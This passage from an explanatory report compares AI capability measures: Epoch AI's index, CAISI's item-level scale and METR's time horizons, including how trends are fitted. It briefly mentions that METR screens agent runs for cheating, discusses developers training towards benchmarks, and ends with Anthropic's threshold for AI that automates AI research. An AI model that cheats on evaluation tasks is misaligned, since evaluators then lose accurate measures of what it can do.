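| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

The changes are small, at most 2.3 points, but they reverse the order of o1 and Claude Opus 4. Some of the difference for Opus 4 may come from its settings, since the paper's estimate is for one reasoning budget.

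These revisions do less harm to comparisons than the changes of edition in the Artificial Analysis index, because Epoch AI recalculates the old models' scores along with the new ones. Values in a chart drawn from a single fit are consistent with each other, but an analyst who combines one model's value from an old chart with another's from a new chart loses that consistency. Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's index, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks, is not comparable with the public one either.

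### Checks on the fit

The most direct check is how well one number per model reproduces the scores. The fit explains an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but only 71% on the wider group with more than 25. Both figures are for scores already used in the fit, so they are a weaker test than predicting new scores.

Ho and colleagues also compared their estimates with METR's time horizons, which they had not used in the fit. They took a random 60% of the models with a time horizon, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and tested the line on the remaining 40%. The R² was 0.85, so the line explained 85% of the variation. Single benchmarks usually did worse. Eighteen shared enough models with METR's data for the same test, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath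 reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so guessing the average would have been more accurate, which is surprising for a test of software work.

An R² of 0.85 still leaves room for large errors on individual models. The fitted line is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Using the paper's capability estimates, it gives the following horizons, next to METR's own estimates on its old task suite:

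| Model | From the line, in minutes | METR's estimate, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 43 | 86 |
| o3 | 108 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 181 | 138 |

The line predicts half the measured horizon for Claude Opus 4 and overestimates the horizons of o3 and GPT-5. That would fit Anthropic's emphasis on long coding jobs, but five models are too few to show it, and the line also underestimates GPT-4. Part of the match with METR arises because both measures rise with release date, so they would correlate to some extent even if they measured different abilities.

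### What one number leaves out

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can describe a model's capabilities. They chose the simplest version to see whether it would work, and they argue for keeping it because it predicts well. They also suggest versions with several dimensions, such as one that would separate out the second pattern Epoch AI found in the scores.

A single scale mainly disadvantages models built for one kind of work. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. In the September data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, released in June 2026, scored 150.5, while its Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.0. The intervals overlap almost entirely, so the index shows no progress between the two. It can't show whether the newer model, whose name suggests it is for programming, is better at programming. A specialised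 model can still score high, as GPT-5.3 Codex did when it set a new record on the index in February 2026.

Epoch AI addresses this with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. Because Epoch AI rescales each index to the level of the general one, the indices can show which models are unusually good at mathematics, but not whether models as a whole have improved more in mathematics than in software.

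### Which benchmarks count, and how much

The fit can weight benchmarks arbitrarily. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would double its influence. Suppose a model's score on a conversation benchmark implies a capability of 0 and its score on a coding benchmark implies 2. If the two benchmarks have equal slopes and noise, the fit estimates a capability near 1. Splitting the coding benchmark, or adding a second one like it, raises the estimate to about 1.33. Ho and colleagues say that results on individual questions would solve the problem, but many benchmarks don't publish them. Using averages let the researchers include more benchmarks.

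A benchmark's slope also affects how much weight its scores get. A score's information about capability grows with the square of the slope, so if WeirdML and ARC-AGI were equally noisy, a score on ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much for a model near 145. Epoch AI describes this as giving more weight to the benchmarks that provide the most signal. That makes sense if all the benchmarks measure one ability, but if they measure several, abstract puzzles get a large weight for a reason unrelated to how much anyone needs a model to solve them.

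The choice of benchmarks can also distort the scale, because developers tend to train for the popular ones and report scores on them. To test for this, Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks created since 2024 by whether a leading developer had published a score on them, and estimated capabilities separately from each group. Estimates from the benchmarks that developers had reported were 0.12 units higher, which equals about two and a half months of progress at the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year. The gap was not much larger than random divisions produced (the average p-value was 0.22). This is mildly reassuring, but a test with about ten benchmarks in each group could easily miss a moderate effect, and a developer can train for a benchmark without publishing a score on it.

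Ho and colleagues also repeated the fit 100 times with random benchmarks removed, and the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the runs. This shows the result does not depend on a few benchmarks, but the test can't reveal a bias shared by the whole collection, which they say probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which report low scores as well as high ones. Epoch AI also says that open-weight models seem to be tuned to benchmarks more aggressively, so the index may understate how far they trail the leading closed models.

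The newest models also have few benchmarks hard enough to measure them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores for five models on three mathematics competitions, all at least 95%. In Epoch AI's September data, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, compared with 2.3 for GPT-5.1, partly because GPT-5.1 is so close to GPT-5, whose value is fixed. When Ho and colleagues' paper came out in 2025, the hardest benchmarks were still far beyond the best models. Ho and colleagues thought the fit had probably overestimated how hard these benchmarks were, since nearly all the scores were close to zero.

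### What a unit means

Ho and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a capability of 3 means. They suggest comparing gaps with a familiar one. For example, o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. They also suggest using the line above to convert capability into a time horizon. They call both approaches speculative and add that many uses of the scale don't need an intuitive unit.

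Epoch AI makes the stronger claim that the scale is linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If so, a steeper trend would mean faster progress. But whether the scale is linear depends on the curve used to fit the benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted the scores as well as the logistic curve did (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). A rise from 50% to 60% is a larger step than one from 90% to 95% on the straight line, but a smaller one on the logistic curve. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone which step is the bigger advance in ability.

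The choice of curve matters less for the index than for a single test, because the index relies mainly on mid-range scores, where the two curves are nearly the same.

### CAISI's item-level version

CAISI uses a related method in its evaluations of Chinese models, but it works with individual tasks instead of benchmark averages. The probability that model i solves task j is

σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. There is no slope, because the model assumes that every task separates strong and weak models equally sharply. CAISI chose this form for its simplicity and its accurate predictions. The two designs differ in most other respects as well:

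| | Epoch Capabilities Index | CAISI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One average score per benchmark | Result on each task |
| Slope | One for each benchmark | The same for every task |
| Test conditions | Vary between sources | CAISI's own scaffolds and token budgets |
| Weights | Follow from slopes, noise and the choice of benchmarks | Equal for each domain, and for each benchmark within a domain |
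| Unit | 20 points between two named models | 400 points for a tenfold rise in the odds of success |

CAISI's unit has a direct meaning because its statistical model has no slope parameter. When an analyst subtracts one AI model's log-odds on a task from another's, the difficulty cancels, and the gap is θ₁ − θ₂ on every task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, calls this property specific objectivity and gives it as one reason this statistical model has a special status in measurement theory. On Epoch AI's scale, the gap in log-odds is α(C₁ − C₂), where the slope α depends on the benchmark. A ten-point lead multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. CAISI's simpler unit requires assuming equal slopes, and the slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 in Epoch AI's example suggest that this assumption is far from true for whole benchmarks.

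Results on single tasks have other uses. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the tasks in its CTF-Archive-Diamond cybersecurity benchmark and used the estimated task difficulties to predict a score of 32% on the full set. An analyst can also notice when a model fails easy tasks but solves much harder ones, which a benchmark average hides. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes this pattern as surprising even if the total score looks ordinary.

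However, estimating so many difficulties takes a lot of models, and CAISI had 35. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions modelled on six widely used benchmarks. They found that classical estimation methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and that faster methods could give unreliable rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities clustered unevenly. Epoch AI's design has fewer difficulties to estimate, but it loses the detail within each benchmark.

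The two scales broadly agree on the order of the four models that CAISI compared in May 2026:

| Model | CAISI's estimate | Epoch AI's index, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 158.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 155.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 149.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 149.3 |

CAISI's and Epoch AI's scales give different relative distances between the models. On CAISI's scale, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 (261 points) is larger than the gap between Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (199). On Epoch AI's, it is smaller (3.7 points against 5.7). Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals are several points wide, so chance may explain some of this, but the choice of tasks probably matters too. Cybersecurity made up a fifth of the weight in CAISI's scale, and GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the tasks in the cybersecurity benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond, while Opus 4.6 solved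 46%. Epoch AI leaves many cybersecurity benchmarks out of its general index.

The choice of tasks made an even larger difference to how DeepSeek V4 Pro compared with older models. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI committed to its own list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and included tests that outsiders could not have trained on. On these benchmarks, the model was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Epoch AI's index shows nearly the same result, with scores of 149.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 150 for GPT-5. The two results are not fully independent, because both organisations use some of the same benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond.

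By July, CAISI was fitting a separate scale for cybersecurity. On the overall scale, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025. On the cybersecurity scale, it matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so GLM-5.2's lag behind the American frontier depended on the scale used.

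## Measuring capability by how long the task takes a person

Epoch AI and CAISI each invented a unit for their scales, but METR uses a familiar one, the time a skilled person needs to do the task. A version's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. Getting from timing people to plotting a time horizon of, say, 12 hours takes many steps, and METR's choices along the way affect the result.

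### From a stopwatch to a dot on the chart

METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks with results that a program can check. Of these, 66 are single steps of programming work that take a person 30 seconds or less. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The last 5 come from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

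To find out how long the tasks take, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agent and asks them to finish as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

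The agent then attempts every task several times, typically six to eight. METR looks for runs in which the agent cheated and then fits a curve to the successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are the two numbers that the fit has to find for each version. This is the curve of item response theory again, with log t in place of an item's difficulty and log h in place of ability. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, which gives

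80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Because some tasks closely resemble each other, METR sorts them into about 80 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as 4 unrelated tasks. To estimate the confidence interval, it randomly redraws families, tasks and attempts many times and refits the curve each time. Finally, it plots each version's horizon on a logarithmic axis against its release date, so steady doubling appears as a straight line.

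Suppose the fit gives an older version a horizon of 2 hours with a slope of 1, and a newer version a horizon of 4 hours with a slope of 0.7 (using natural logarithms). The curves then predict these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 81% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 62% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 38% |

In the table, the older version has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. For the newer version, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 240 × (1/4)^(1/0.7), or about 33 minutes. The 50% horizon has therefore doubled, while the 80% horizon has risen by only about 3 minutes. A customer who needs half-hour jobs done reliably would hardly notice the new release, but one with day-long jobs would find it almost twice as successful.

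Real versions can differ in the same way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, a record at the time, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Those two horizons imply a shallow slope of about 0.58, which predicts that Opus 4.5 fails about 8% of four-minute tasks.

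The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of those outcomes must depend on something other than length, such as the kind of work.

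METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a single broken task could distort the result.

### Why human time can join easy tests to hard ones

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how measuring tasks by the time they take a person makes it possible to compare models with very different abilities. GPT-2, from 2019, could barely write a coherent paragraph, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write complex programs in one go. No benchmark has questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR could combine three sets of tasks because human completion time puts a ten-second task and an eight-hour one on the same scale.

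The earlier designs linked an old test to a new one through models with scores on both. METR links them through the times people take to complete the tasks. Because METR saves those times, the link remains when a developer retires a model. In principle, METR can extend the scale to longer tasks by timing people on them, without running any old version again.

The method works only if human time tracks difficulty for the AI. The match can be imperfect, because the curve allows for chance, but a tenfold increase in human time should make a task harder for the model by about the same amount whether the task is short or long. The relation should also be similar for versions built for different work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) offered evidence for the general relation. It found that human time strongly predicted whether the models of the day succeeded, and that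 they almost never failed the shortest tasks. METR attributed this to agents having more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any one of them.

That announcement, in March 2025, also introduced the trend that made the chart famous. The 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which multiplies it by 3.3 in a year. An exponential curve fitted the points much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the later revisions, METR had already seen signs of a faster pace in 2024, with a doubling every three to five months, but had only six data points.

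### The suite runs out of hard tasks

Estimating a version's time horizon requires tasks it fails as well as tasks it solves. If it solves nearly everything, any sufficiently long horizon fits its results, so they set only a lower bound on its ability. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 partly for this reason, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as "nearly saturated". None of the tasks in the new suite takes a person more than 30 hours.

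Claude Opus 4.6 arrived the same month. METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On METR's own trend since 2023, that range spans almost 16 months of progress. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the estimate was off. METR's David Rein publicly warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

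The raw results are more reliable than the horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In early March she abandoned that forecast as much too low, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

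In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon as "at least 16 hours". A notice on the chart now warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above that, so a better model could only have received the same lower bound.

The 80% horizon falls at shorter tasks than the 50% horizon, and the suite has many of these, so an analyst could keep comparing versions at 80% for a while after the 50% comparison had broken down. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at about 4 hours, read off METR's chart, which is far below the length at which the suite runs out of tasks. But the 80% reading depends more on the shape of the fitted curve.

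### The longer suite of November 2026

METR published a new chart on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. They warn in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and the post covers how METR estimated task difficulty, its modelling method and its robustness checks.

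Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report of the same day. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks that call for judgement. The exponential growth continued on tasks with checkable answers, but the models did worse on the open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

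That pace multiplies the horizon by ten in a year, against 6.9 on the suite of January 2026. (Some news reports credit the original chart with a doubling every four months. Its figure was seven.)

As a rough check, going from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings, or a little over six months at the new pace. GPT-6 Astra was available by September, seven months after Opus 4.6, which is close to that estimate. This is only mildly reassuring, because the starting point could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

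The doubling time fell by about a sixth, from 4.3 months, but this is not enough to conclude that progress has sped up. It had already fallen by a fifth when METR changed its task suite in January, so new tasks alone could account for a change of this size.

Measuring longer tasks also requires deciding what counts as a single task. METR requires a task to be a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as one-hour tasks, whereas debugging a complex system can be a single long task, because each repair uncovers problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before.

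Cotra doubts that many tasks of several weeks are impossible to divide into shorter ones. Several people couldn't usefully split the work of fixing one failing test, but a month of programming usually breaks down into pieces that different people can do in parallel, and a project that takes years always should. If very long jobs are mostly bundles of shorter ones, an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to continue indefinitely, with some copies managing and others carrying out the pieces. Its time horizon would then rise sharply without a matching rise in ability.

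Cotra expects this to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects but not all, since cutting a six-month project into clean pieces might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, so that a job wouldn't count as long merely because it has many independent parts. But this would be much harder to measure, since METR would have to time teams instead of individuals.

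### How much the fitted curve contributes

In March 2026, METR published a note on how much its estimates from the January 2026 suite depended on choices in the analysis. It began with a mistake METR had just corrected, a penalty on steep slopes in the fitting procedure that had made every curve a little too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve reaches 50% at longer tasks, so removing the penalty cut some recent horizons by up to 20%. Horizons for earlier models changed less, so the mistake had also made the recent trend look steeper than it was.

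Occasional failures on trivial tasks have a similar effect. If a version has a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1, the curve predicts that it fails a one-minute task about once in 700 attempts. A slope of 0.6 makes that failure about 14 times as likely, so when the version does fail such a task, the fitted slope becomes shallower and the whole curve shifts.

To demonstrate this, METR edited Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the edit improved the record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. This casts doubt on The Decoder's conclusion that Opus 4.5 mainly performs well on longer tasks, because a few careless failures on short tasks could have produced the gap between its long 50% horizon and its short 80% one.

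The note then tried about a dozen other curves, including some with a small fixed chance of failure on any task and some with no fixed shape. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2. Estimates for other models changed less, because more of the suite's tasks are longer than their horizons. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models and raised their 80% horizons.

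To choose between the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it from the rest. A logistic curve with one slope for all models gave the best predictions. Under that curve, every version has the same ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons, so on a log scale the chart of 80% horizons is the 50% chart moved down. If the common slope is right, the apparent difference between versions that are better at long tasks and versions that are more reliable at short ones is mostly noise, at least on this suite.

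All these effects are smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks in the suite, which METR estimates is often a factor of two in either direction.

### Errors in the human times

The curve treats t as exactly known, but people differ a lot in speed. The same note estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. When researchers guessed the length, 80% of their guesses fell within a factor of 4.

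Errors in the human times don't cancel out for the longest tasks, because the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be the ones whose times METR has overestimated. A model that solves a "20-hour" task may have solved one that would really take a person 12 hours. METR tried to measure the bias by adding more noise to the human times, seeing how much the horizons grew, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that frontier models' horizons were about 30% too long, though METR could not rule out any figure from 0% to 60%. Capping all task lengths at eight hours cut recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

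Failed human attempts bias the estimate in the opposite direction, because METR averages only the times of people who finished. Those who gave up would presumably have needed longer, so the recorded time is too short. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

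Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is because if all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, which moves the whole line up on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. The slope of METR's chart is therefore more reliable than any value on it.

This protection disappears if the error grows with the length of the task. Suppose one version can do tasks that take people 30 minutes, and another, released 20 months later, can do tasks that would take the same people 16 hours. The horizon has grown 32-fold, which is five doublings of four months each. But if METR gave the longest tasks to its strongest workers, who finished in 8 hours, the horizon would appear to have grown only 16-fold, doubling every five months. ErnestScribbler says this is the one bias that can't be tested with the published data, and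 has asked METR for the data needed to test it.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

A straight line on a logarithmic chart suggests steady progress, with each doubling of task length counting the same. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian and Drew Nguyen (2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Fithian and Nguyen instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, using item response theory and a flexible curve called a spline.

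The result was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for an AI system than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their estimates also predicted results left out of the fit better than METR's did.

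Suppose a 30-minute task is only 0.2 log-odds units harder than a 2-minute task, and a version solves half of the 2-minute tasks. If its successor gains 0.2 units of ability, it solves half of the 30-minute tasks. The time horizon has then grown 15-fold, although the success rate on 2-minute tasks has risen only from 50% to 55%.

Much of METR's chart passes through this region. Lee gives approximate horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. By Fithian and Nguyen's curve, most of that tenfold gain required little extra ability. The 18-fold gain from o1 to Opus 4.6, which took 14 months, lies almost entirely where the scale is close to linear. So on a scale of difficulty for AI, recent progress would look faster relative to 2023 and 2024 than it does on METR's chart.

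Horizons within the flat stretch are also hard to estimate precisely, because a tiny change in success rates shifts them a lot. This may be why the horizons of GPT-4 and GPT-4o dropped so much when METR changed its tasks or its software.

A 50% horizon is still meaningful, since "This version solves about half of the five-hour tasks in the suite" uses units that people understand. But multiples of human time can't be read as amounts of ability. Fithian and Nguyen recommend publishing a plot of human time against AI difficulty with every set of horizons, especially as suites grow to include longer tasks. No one knows yet whether the curve has another flat stretch, or a steep one, between a day and a month.

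### A yardstick made of software work

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they measure the speciality of a version built for long coding jobs but not that of a version built for conversation. Developers also moved towards this kind of work over the years the chart covers. Later versions are therefore more likely to have been built for it, and part of the slope may reflect that shift of effort rather than a general rise in ability.

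*How to game the METR plot* makes a sharper version of this argument. Only 14 tasks in METR's original suite fell in the range of lengths that decided the leading models' horizons, and most were hacking puzzles or machine learning jobs, which OpenAI had openly targeted with its Codex models. A developer could hire contractors to write similar exercises, train on them and move up the chart. The essay argues that METR measures what the companies are already working on, but it does not accuse anyone of training on such exercises for the sake of the chart. The incentive to do so has since grown. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing over their models' horizons, in front of investors who follow the chart closely.

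With so few tasks, solving one or two more can noticeably change the measured horizon. If those 14 tasks alone determined the horizon, and the curve had the slope implied by Opus 4.5's two readings, solving 9 of them instead of 7 would multiply the horizon by about 2.7. The real effect would be smaller because the shorter and longer tasks in the suite also affect the fitted curve.

When METR excluded the public tasks from its January 2026 suite, about 15% of the total, most models' time horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from the five RE-Bench problems. On the one about training a small chat model, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus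 4.6 is unusually good in general at making things run faster or score higher. Still, that narrow skill added almost five hours to the model's horizon, which readers of the chart took as a measure of how long a job it could handle.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. His two main complaints are that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a very small, biased sample, made up largely of METR's peers. METR's list of the differences from real work supports the first complaint. A program scores every task, so goals can't be very open-ended. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with others, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks carry a heavy penalty for mistakes.

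The complaint about the tasks is strong, and METR concedes much of it. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the results as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR also says that its task times are for a newcomer, such as a freelancer or a recent hire, and that an expert who knows the project would probably need less time. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a professional's day of work.

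The complaint about the sample casts more doubt on the level of the horizons than on the trend, because the bias would change the slope only if it differed between short tasks and long ones. Nobody has been able to rule that out. His conclusion that we learn almost nothing from the chart is too strong for software work with checkable results, since Opus 4.6 solved most of the long software tasks in the suite, whatever their exact length in hours. His doubts are more justified for other kinds of work.

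METR found similar exponential growth in several other domains, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The similar growth is some evidence that the chart reflects more than the industry's turn to coding. But developers also train for other tests with checkable answers, so scores on all of them can rise quickly while AI improves more slowly at work that is harder to measure.

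*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, reports that few benchmarks outside software record human times. It also treats as an open question what counts as "the same" task for models of different eras. For example, a model without tools has to do the arithmetic itself to multiply two tables of numbers, while a model with tools can do it with one line of code. The task takes a person the same amount of time in both cases.

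Human time is a poor measure of how hard everyday computer work is for agents, one area where researchers did collect human times. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on tasks such as operating programs through their windows and menus, and estimates how long each task would take a skilled user. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, but so were 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones. Agents took more steps on tasks that took people longer, as METR's approach would predict, but their success was only loosely related to human time because an agent can fail a two-minute task by misreading the screen. A later version that only saw the screen better might therefore have a much longer time horizon on such tasks without being any better at long ones.

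## Estimating the rate of progress from a series of versions

Once several versions have scores on the same scale, in index points or hours of human work, an analyst can fit a line to the scores and estimate the rate of progress from its slope. The slope depends on which versions the analyst includes, which configuration represents each one, and whether and where the line has a break.

Suppose a developer releases five large versions six months apart and a cheaper, smaller one at month 15. Only the last two large versions have an effort setting.

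| Month | Score at the default setting | Score at the highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | none |
| 6 | 105 | none |
| 12 | 110 | none |
| 15 (small version) | 107 | none |
| 18 | 115 | 118 |
| 24 | 120 | 126 |

Least-squares lines through these scores give the rates below. In the broken lines, the version at the break belongs to both segments.

| Versions and setting | Line | Points per year |
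|---|---|---|
| All six, default | straight | 9.6 |
| Five large, default | straight | 10 |
| Five large, highest effort | straight | 13 |
| Five large, highest effort | broken at month 6 | 10, then 14.2 |
| Five large, highest effort | broken at month 12 | 10, then 16 |
| Five large, highest effort | broken at month 18 | 11.8, then 16 |

The effort setting affects the estimate most. At default effort the rate of progress is constant, but at the highest effort it increases by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, depending on where the trend is assumed to break. Customers who pay for the extra reasoning do get the extra gain, but a comparison at equal budgets would leave it out.

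Most analysts drop versions like the small one. Ho and colleagues fit their trend only to frontier models, those with the highest estimated capability at release, and find a gain of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). This rule keeps cheap models from pulling the trend line down, but it also favours models that scored high by chance. If one version scores three points too high by chance, it is included, and a successor that is really two points better looks worse and is left out.

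### Testing for a change of pace

Ho and colleagues tried to detect accelerations automatically. Their procedure fits a line with one break to the frontier models, estimates the break's position from the data, and reports an acceleration if the later slope exceeds the earlier one by a set factor. To test this, they simulated benchmark scores in which the pace of progress suddenly doubles. With moderate noise, the procedure detected the change within two to three months. Detection time depended far more on noise than on the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long.

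They also simulated worlds with no acceleration. The procedure still reported acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. This is probably because the procedure chooses the breakpoint to fit the data, and a handful of noisy points can often be split somewhere that makes the later part look steeper.

If the pace doubled in 20 periods out of 100 and the procedure caught every case, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods, so only 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

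On the real data, the procedure put a break in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95, just under the preset threshold of 2. METR's time horizons also began doubling faster in 2024, which supports the finding, although the two measures cover many of the same models. The break falls several months before the first reasoning models, which are usually used to explain the faster pace, so its date is probably imprecise.

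Over a three-year forecast, the straight line adds 1.65 units and the later segment of the broken line adds 2.07. The difference is about 40% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

A stricter approach is to compare how well different curves predict data they were not fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for four capability metrics, using several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Testing on unseen data guards against breaks in the trend that only fit noise, because they tend to predict badly. It reveals little about a very recent break, since few later scores exist to predict.

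### Anthropic's slope ratio and a safety decision

A trend of this kind factored into a safety decision in April 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI that can automate AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. The worry is a feedback loop in which each model helps build a better one sooner.

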